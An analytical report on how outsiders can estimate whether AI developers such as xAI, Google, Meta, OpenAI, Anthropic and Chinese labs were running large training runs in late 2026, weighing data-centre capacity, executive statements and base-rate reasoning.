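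News reports can make a training run look more recent than it was. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) presented the end of V9-Medium's training as early June news, but Musk had announced it in May.

### Why 10 trillion parameters may not mean a bigger run

As with OpenAI's rumoured Bel, outsiders can't work out the size of a training run from ten trillion parameters alone, because a model may use only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024).

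Suppose xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model uses 5% of its weights for each token and its 1.5-trillion-parameter model uses a third. Each would then use about 500 billion weights per token, so training either one on the same data would take about the same compute, even though one is nearly seven times as large. If xAI trained the smaller model on more data, it would take more compute than the larger one.

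In July, Musk said the 2-trillion-parameter model would run almost as fast as the 1.5-trillion one, IT之家 reports. The simplest explanation is that both use a similar number of parameters per token, in which case the extra half trillion added little to the training compute, though xAI could also have made its software faster. So Grok 4.6 was a bigger model than Grok 4.5, but its pretraining run may have been about the same size.

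### Grok 4.8, Grok 5 and the gun range

In November, Musk was unusually clear about which phase of training Grok 4.8 had reached. "Training (aka pre-training) is done," he wrote in a post quoted by The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He added that the model was now in reinforcement learning (RL) and that its test scores were starting to climb. xAI had lost some time by rewriting its RL and inference software from scratch.

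IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk, asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, replied, "Not as good." A chief executive has little reason to invent an unfavourable comparison, so his account of Grok 4.8 is fairly believable. His date for Grok 5 is less reliable because it is a forecast, and he called Colossus 2 a gigawatt cluster months before it was one. If he is right, Grok 5 will be ready between about 10 January and 10 February 2027, which would mean it was in late pretraining or RL in early December.

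Musk has also said what individual buildings at Colossus 2 are for, which outsiders almost never learn about any site. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* summarises his posts of 31 October. Two buildings, Macroharder and Minihard, each have 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips set up for training. A third with the same equipment, on a former police gun range, was due in late November. The fourth, a former warehouse for Spam canned meat, was to get about 200,000 chips for inference in December. It needs a much simpler network and half as much optical fibre, because chips handling separate requests don't have to exchange updates constantly.

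A GB300 is about as fast as a GB200 in 16-bit training, so xAI could do a run three times the size of Grok 3's in about 73 days using just one of the campus's training buildings.

All of this comes from Musk's posts, and when he wrote them SpaceX had published nothing about the two newest buildings. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* says those buildings may not contain any racks of chips yet. Musk also didn't say whose models the training buildings were for, and xAI leases part of the campus to Anthropic and Cursor.

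There was about a 60% chance that xAI was doing a next-scale run, in pretraining or RL, in early December 2026. It was almost certainly training something large, but the run may not have been next-scale. xAI has been finishing new base models every few months, which a company can do with fairly modest runs.

### Who uses Google's chips?

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly five million H100 chips' worth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But it also runs a search engine, a video site, an advertising business and a cloud service on the same kinds of chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, which serves both companies that rent chips for their own models and companies that pay to use Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google DeepMind,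 the division that develops Gemini, shares the other half with other systems, such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI's analyst guesses that Gemini and DeepMind's other work take slightly under half of the total, but calls these estimates tentative.

A single site is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists the user of the Nebraska site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The site's computing power more than doubled, from 88,000 to 199,000 H100-equivalents, when a third building opened around the end of June. Those chips could be used to train Gemini, rank search results or serve a cloud customer. Google also has compute at more than a dozen sites and a lot of experience training across them, so it wouldn't need one huge campus to train the next Gemini.

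Some developers also use other companies' chips. Meta rents computing power from Google, and Google was paying SpaceX for computing power in June, Tesla Mag reports.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue because of "compute trade-offs to support frontier AI development". This is good evidence that Google puts serious resources into new models, but it doesn't show that a large training run was under way, since research and serving Gemini also take compute. Customers used almost 25 trillion tokens of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in its first three days, and Pichai said the company was short of capacity to serve it. A successful launch can leave fewer chips for training the next model.

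### What Google has said about Gemini 4 and Gemini 5

Developers rarely announce the start of a pretraining run, but Google did in July 2026. "We have started our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4," the company wrote, in a statement quoted by Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. The run was over by September. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, said at a conference that Gemini 4's base training was complete and that his teams were now improving its performance and reliability, according to DonanımHaber's *Google’ın Türk yapay zeka lideri açıkladı*. Google gave a few security specialists access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date of *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

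So outsiders had two to three months' warning of Argon and could see roughly how long the run took, which is rare. The run either lasted less than the usual three months or had started some time before Google mentioned it. Google didn't say whether "most ambitious" meant more FLOP, more data or a new method.

The models that followed Argon probably didn't need another large pretraining run. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, only 15 days after Argon's general release. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that Carbon was "building on Gemini 4 Argon", and the two models have the same introductory price. Carbon is therefore most likely Argon's base model with more post-training. It became generally available on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Kavukcuoglu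 described it as a balance between performance and cost, so it may be a smaller model.

The evidence about Gemini 5 is much vaguer. EconoTimes' *Pichai Expects Gemini 5.0 to Improve on Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in October Pichai said he expected it to be a substantial advance on Argon, based on Google's research and internal model assessments, but gave no timetable. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next generations of Gemini. But that could refer only to small experiments. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the Kavukcuoglu interview behind the story didn't describe the full training process.

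A model's training can also go wrong without outsiders hearing about it. Pichai said in May that a big update, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. Google was still testing it with partners in July and never released it. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* covers a lawsuit by investors who allege that Pichai made the model seem on track when its training was disappointing. If the case gets far enough, Google may have to hand over internal training records, but probably too late to help anyone anticipate a model.

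There was perhaps a 50% chance that Google was doing a next-scale run in early December, and such a run was more likely to be RL than pretraining. Google was improving the Gemini 4 models very quickly, and a next-scale pretraining run would have to be three times the size of one it had started only about five months earlier. At the industry's usual growth rate, Google would not start a run that large until around March 2027.

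### Meta's two giant sites

Press reports often mention two Meta sites together, but only Prometheus, in Ohio, could have been training anything in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site went from no working chips in September 2025 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents in January and 760,000 in late May. It was on course for about a million by October. A 100-day training run on the May capacity alone could use at most 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times the estimate for Grok 4.

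Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had nothing running in April, and Epoch AI expected that it still wouldn't on 1 December. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would make it larger than any site operating today. Hyperion is therefore evidence about Meta's ambitions for 2028 but not about its next model.

Meta also uses its chips for the systems that choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook, which have large models of their own. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that these systems and frontier AI each used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Meta gave frontier AI more priority later that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so its next model could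 be in training at another company's data center.

Meta's current models are called Muse. Hindustan Times reports that one of the newest, Muse Wonder Full, scored 50 in late October on an index of nine AI tests, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. Being behind with this much hardware gives Meta a strong motive to try a larger run, but it could have decided to improve its methods first, so neither the motive nor the hardware shows whether pretraining for Muse's successor had begun. There was about a 45% chance that Meta had a next-scale run under way in early December.

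### Chinese developers

Chinese developers often reveal more about finished models than American ones do. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can count them and see how many the model uses per token. DeepSeek's V3 report also gave the amount of training data, 14.8 trillion tokens, so outsiders could calculate the compute:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. No American developer has published spending figures comparable to those in the stock-market filings of Z.ai and MiniMax. But this information comes out after training. DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 models, so the V3 figures help calibrate estimates but don't show what the company was training in December 2026.

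Evidence from purchases is weaker in China than elsewhere. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 designed to comply with the first rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, more than a year before V3 came out. Developers can use stockpiled chips for years, so a fall in purchases doesn't necessarily mean less training. Some chips also enter China illegally, and their buyers have good reason to hide them.

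Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, because the controls apply mainly to where a chip is shipped. Nvidia's accounts or a customs record would then show a sale to a data centre company in, say, Malaysia. Epoch AI tracks one site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and another on the Indonesian island of Batam with about 84,000 in April. It names no user for either, and no public evidence establishes that a Chinese developer uses them. But counting only chips in China could miss a whole training run at a site like these. A developer might also pretrain abroad and use its chips in China to serve customers, in which case its purchases at home would mostly reflect demand for its products rather than training.

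The best-documented site in China is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which doubled to about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. That is less than an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, but enough for a run about the size of Grok 3's in 100 days. A next-scale run only has to be large compared with the same developer's earlier models, so a Chinese developer can take a big step up without one of the world's largest data centres. A site like Zhangbei could do a run with three times the compute of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over two days, though V4 and its successors presumably need far more than that.

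In July Musk compared his 2-trillion model with Kimi 3, made by Moonshot AI. By late October Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 on the index where Muse scored 50. As with Carbon, a small change in version number after about three months suggests more post-training on the same base model. At least one Chinese company was quite likely doing a next-scale run in early December, because so many of them train large models, but outsiders have little basis for saying which one.

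The percentages below are the author's own estimates and cover a next-scale run in either pretraining or RL in early December 2026.

| Developer | Strongest evidence | Date | What it shows | Confidence that a next-scale run is under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Musk's remarks on Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 | 10 November 2026 | One model in RL and a stronger one planned for early 2027, sizes unknown | About 60% |
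| Google | Announcement that Gemini 4's pretraining had started | July 2026 | A very large run that ended by September; nothing comparable for Gemini 5 | About 50% |
| Meta | Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus | May 2026 | Enough chips for a very large run, use unknown | About 45% |
| Alibaba | Epoch AI's estimate for Zhangbei | January 2026 | Enough chips for a run about the size of Grok 3's, use unknown | About 35% |
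| DeepSeek | Technical report on V3 | December 2024 | The compute behind an old model | About 35% |
| Moonshot AI | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro | By late October 2026 | Continued work on Kimi, probably post-training | About 30% |

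## How reliable are these inferences?

An outsider who knows only how often a developer trains large models can estimate the base rate, which is the chance that a run is under way on any given day. For large developers, this rate is high enough that someone who always guessed "yes" would be right fairly often, so one correct guess doesn't prove that the guesser had good evidence.

### How often a large run is under way

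Suppose pretraining takes three months and a developer starts a new base model every 12 months. The chance that the developer is pretraining on a random day is then 25%. If it starts a new model every nine months, the chance is 33%.

Including reinforcement learning (RL) raises the estimate. Suppose the developer also does one large RL run for each base model, and that this takes three months too. If RL always comes after pretraining, the developer is doing one or the other for 6 months out of every 9 or 12, which is 50% to 67% of the time. If their timing is unrelated, they sometimes overlap, and the figure falls to between 44% and 56%. So before looking at evidence about a particular company, an outsider should put the chance that a large run is under way at about 50%.

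These figures depend on the assumed schedule, and real schedules are irregular. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Kantrowitz described as its latest "foundational model", only 133 days before GPT-6 Astra. If Astra also had a new base model, the gap between the two releases was much shorter than nine months. *GPT-6*, a reference page on the site LifeArchitect, puts Astra's pretraining between about January and July 2026 but gives no basis for those dates. If they are right, OpenAI spent about half the year pretraining that one model.

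However, not every large run is next-scale. If a developer's pretraining runs grow fivefold a year, the industry's usual rate, they triple in size about every eight months. If each next-scale run lasts three months, the base rate for one being underway at any given time is 37%. OpenAI's rate was much lower in the two and a half years after it released GPT-4. Its only known pretraining run of about three times GPT-4's size in that period was GPT-4.5's, which lasted 90 to 165 days, or 10% to 18% of the time.

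Reliability also depends on whether the question is about one company or all of them. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, the earliest being Grok 3 in February 2025. If each took three months to train, an average of about four such runs would have been under way at any time over those two years. Somebody is therefore almost certainly training a very large model right now, but this is little evidence that any particular developer is.

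### How new evidence should change the estimate

To weigh a piece of evidence, an outsider has to compare how likely it would be if a training run were under way with how likely it would be if there were no run. The ratio of the two determines how much to revise the estimated probability of a run.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large developer has a training run under way in 30 of 100 months, a base rate of 30%. Large developers open new clusters all the time, so suppose also that this one has recently opened a cluster in 90% of the months with a run and 80% of the months without one.

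| | Months with a run | Months without a run | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| A new cluster has opened | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| An employee has said publicly that pretraining has begun | 6 | 0.7 | 90% |
| No employee has said so | 24 | 69.3 | 26% |

The new cluster raises the estimate only from 30% to 33%, even though it may have cost tens of billions of dollars. The employee's statement raises it to 90%, because in this example employees make such statements in 20% of months with a training run and 1% of months without one.

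Finding no sign of a training run lowers the estimate only slightly, to 26%, because developers usually say nothing during pretraining.

### Ten stories about one contract

Suppose a developer signs a large contract for chips, and such contracts are 1.5 times as common when a training run is under way as when it isn't. A reader who started with a 30% estimate that a run is under way should raise it to 39%. If ten news outlets report the contract and the reader treats each story as separate evidence, the estimate will wrongly rise to 96%.

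More news stories can make it more certain that the contract exists, at least if the reporters have their own sources, but they don't make the contract stronger evidence of training. Even someone who had read the signed contract should put the probability of training no higher than 39%.

The same mistake is easy to make with other evidence about capacity. A satellite image of a data centre, the landlord's accounts and the tenant's announcement may all concern the same chips. They are useful for checking each other, but once they agree on the number of chips, a fourth source for that number adds almost nothing about what the chips are doing.

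The claim that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs appeared in many articles. It came from OpenAI's launch statement, Jensen Huang's post on X, and Greg Brockman's remark in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). Brockman is OpenAI's president, so his remark and the launch statement count as one source. Huang's company supplied the chips, so he might have known the number independently, but he might also have repeated OpenAI's figure.

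Calculations can also be mistaken for confirmation. The earlier power calculation shows that 400,000 GPUs would fit at Abilene, but it doesn't make a training run on all of them any more likely. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) calls its own version of the calculation a hypothesis.

The same check applies to the earlier estimates for individual developers. The 55% chance that OpenAI was doing a next-scale pretraining run is well above the base rate of 30%. To justify that increase, the evidence as a whole has to be nearly three times as likely if there was a run as if there wasn't. That seems reasonable given how quickly OpenAI's base models were improving, but it is a judgement. The estimates for Google and Meta, at 50% and 45% for either kind of run, are close to what the base rate alone would give. Knowing about the Prometheus data centre therefore barely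 changes the estimate for Meta.

### GPT-5 and the forecast for GPT-6

GPT-5 is a good test of these inferences because many people were wrong about it. If it had followed the trend of earlier versions, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer. But it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, as the first section described.

Epoch AI's September 2025 explanation starts with the better returns on post-training, which had made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

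That explains why a smaller model could be good enough, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training has to run the model many times, so experiments on a bigger model are slower and more expensive, and OpenAI would also have needed more good training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August.

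The public evidence had been mixed, and spending was a misleading guide to the size of the final training run. GPT-5's final run was no bigger than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

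OpenAI's chip count, on the other hand, was useful as an upper limit, because it gave outsiders reason to doubt that GPT-5 would be 100 times bigger than GPT-4. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. He said that using about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

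GPT-5 may still have involved a training run at a new scale, because OpenAI greatly increased post-training. A claim in spring 2025 that OpenAI was training at a new scale could have been true of reinforcement learning but not of pretraining.

In the same article, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Expanding post-training had taken little compute only because it started so small. If post-training began at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, one estimate that Epoch AI cites, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take nearly as much compute as tripling everything, and developers would have to return to larger training runs. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good data or training tasks might hinder this. It also noted that training compute is hard to define when a developer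 uses a large model to generate data for a smaller one.

The forecast was almost certainly right about total compute, although OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-6 Astra. With 100,000 GB200 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speeds, OpenAI would have passed Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 in about a week. Even if GPT-4.5 used as much compute as 100,000 H100s could provide in 165 days at 30% utilisation, the Astra run would have passed that total in 49 days.

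It is less clear how much of this was pretraining. Brockman said in the Thompson interview, as quoted by PC Gamer, that "so much of" Astra's compute goes into safety and alignment. If most of the run was RL, which uses chips less efficiently, the comparison with GPT-4.5 would be closer.

Outsiders can't score You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, Nesov estimates the pretraining of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them. If so, the forecast was wrong by about a year. But Nesov's figure is also an outside estimate, and the rough calculation for Mythos in the Anthropic section gave 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Even outsiders who know a great deal about data centres may be unable to tell whether a finished model's pretraining passed a threshold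 like 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What Anthropic's postponed run teaches

In November 2026, Anthropic's capacity, spending and pace of releases were all compatible with a new pretraining run. Anthropic had planned to start one that month but had postponed it.

Anthropic's capacity, spending and releases would have looked the same if the run had started on time. The company had plenty of other uses for its chips, including the smaller-scale research that continued during the delay, and the models it released in November came from earlier training. In terms of the worked example, this evidence was equally likely with or without a run, so it shouldn't have changed the estimate.

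An outsider who understood this would have stayed close to the base rate of about 30%. Anthropic's statement in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model justified a much lower estimate, and was stronger evidence than all the satellite images of New Carlisle. To get from 30% to 5%, an outsider has to think the statement about eight times as likely if there was no run as if there was one, which is reasonable for a specific statement in a legal document.

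Investors' reactions weren't reliable evidence either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy them.

The case is a limited test because outsiders learned of the November date only from Anthropic's announcement that it had changed. The GPT-5 case is limited too, because Epoch AI estimated both models' compute from incomplete information. Outsiders can rarely check their inferences against an independently confirmed answer, so nobody can calculate how often such inferences are right.

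### Can a company hide a training run?

Epoch AI argues in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that AI development on this scale is hard to keep secret. A gigawatt site can involve thousands of construction workers from many organisations, and vetting them all is difficult. OpenAI's Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI concludes that the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, is somewhat misleading.

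Epoch AI's own progress supports this. In November 2025 its database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. A year later the database covered an estimated 46% of that power. Companies can make the search harder by using vague language in planning documents. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* warns that a data centre may appear in local records as a "technology campus" or as "advanced manufacturing". But the guide also lists signs of such a project, including a huge plot of land near high-voltage lines and plans for a new substation.

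The argument is right about large buildings, but a training run happens inside one. Only the people who work on the run need to know about it, and most of them have signed confidentiality agreements and own shares in the company. Similarly, tens of thousands of people worked at the Manhattan Project's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and most of them didn't know what it was making.

Epoch AI largely accepts this. The same article says that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the compute in a finished data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a similar warning from Epoch AI's website, which also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals to rent particular sites are sometimes secret.

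Still, knowing a new site's capacity can come close to knowing its use when the site has no other plausible purpose. The best example is xAI's Colossus 1 in the autumn of 2024. xAI owned the site and used it itself, and it had far fewer customers than OpenAI, so it had little need for 100,000 H100s except to train models. An outsider who inferred that a next-scale training run was under way there would have been right. xAI released Grok 3 the following February. Training it took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which at 40% utilisation would have kept all 100,000 chips busy for 134 days, most of the time between the site's opening and the release.

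Such cases have become rarer as developers have gained customers. Even Colossus 1 now has a tenant, Anthropic, that serves many customers. Experiments are nearly always another plausible purpose.

Being far from big cities doesn't rule out a data center serving customers either. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes about 10 seconds to write a typical 1,000-word answer, so users wouldn't notice the distance. The network inside the building would be a better clue to what the chips are for, but outsiders normally learn about it only if someone like Elon Musk describes it.

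The largest pretraining runs are the hardest to keep secret. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that developers would keep doing most training in single data centres for the next two years. If so, only a handful of known sites could hold a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and outsiders could confidently rule one out for any developer without access to them. This wouldn't work for RL, or for a pretraining run that a developer splits across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Still, capacity is generally much more useful for ruling out a run than for showing that one is under way.

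### Comparing the kinds of evidence

The earliest evidence tends to be the least specific. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Outsiders therefore see the buildings long before anyone has decided what to train in them. Statements about a particular run usually come only weeks before it starts, or after it has finished.

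In the table, lead time means how long before a training run the evidence normally becomes available. The ratings are the author's judgements, based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Evidence | What it shows | Lead time | Typical error | How easily a developer could shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | A site's location and how much computing it could hold | One to three and a half years for a new site, none for an existing one | Power usually within a factor of 1.4, at worst about two | Hard to hide a large site, easy to hide the tenant |
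| Chip sales | How many chips suppliers have shipped | About three months | Crediting the wrong company with the chips | Hard |
| Contracts and leases | How much capacity a developer has reserved | Often 12 to 18 months | Late deliveries, and published totals that differ twofold | Fairly easy, by choosing what to announce and when |
| Company accounts | How much goes to research and how much to customers | None, since they come out months after the spending | Mistaking experiments for final runs, which may be only 10% to 23% of research spending | Hard to falsify, easy to keep vague |
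| Job advertisements | Skills and projects the company wants | Up to a year | Often unrelated to any particular run | Very easy |
| Leaks | Sometimes a model's name and phase of training | Usually none, since most come near release | Wrong names and dates | Fairly easy, by leaking selectively |
| Executives' promises | That the company wants people to expect a better model | Varies | No size, date or phase of training | Very easy |
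| Admissions of delay, especially in legal documents | Whether the company has postponed a particular run | Weeks to months | Probably small, but outsiders can't check | The company controls the wording, but lying is risky |
| Published test scores | How good a model is | None | Compute estimates off by a factor of 2.2 on average | Fairly easy, by choosing the tests |
| EU notices | Expected compute of a new base model | Weeks, but only for the European Commission | The company may change its plans | Hard, because of possible fines |
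| Evaluators inside the company | Potentially whether a run is under way | None, or a few weeks | The public version may leave out the answer | Easy, by limiting access or redacting reports |
| A new release | What the developer was training months earlier | None | Reading too much into the version number | Very easy to choose the name, harder to fake the abilities |
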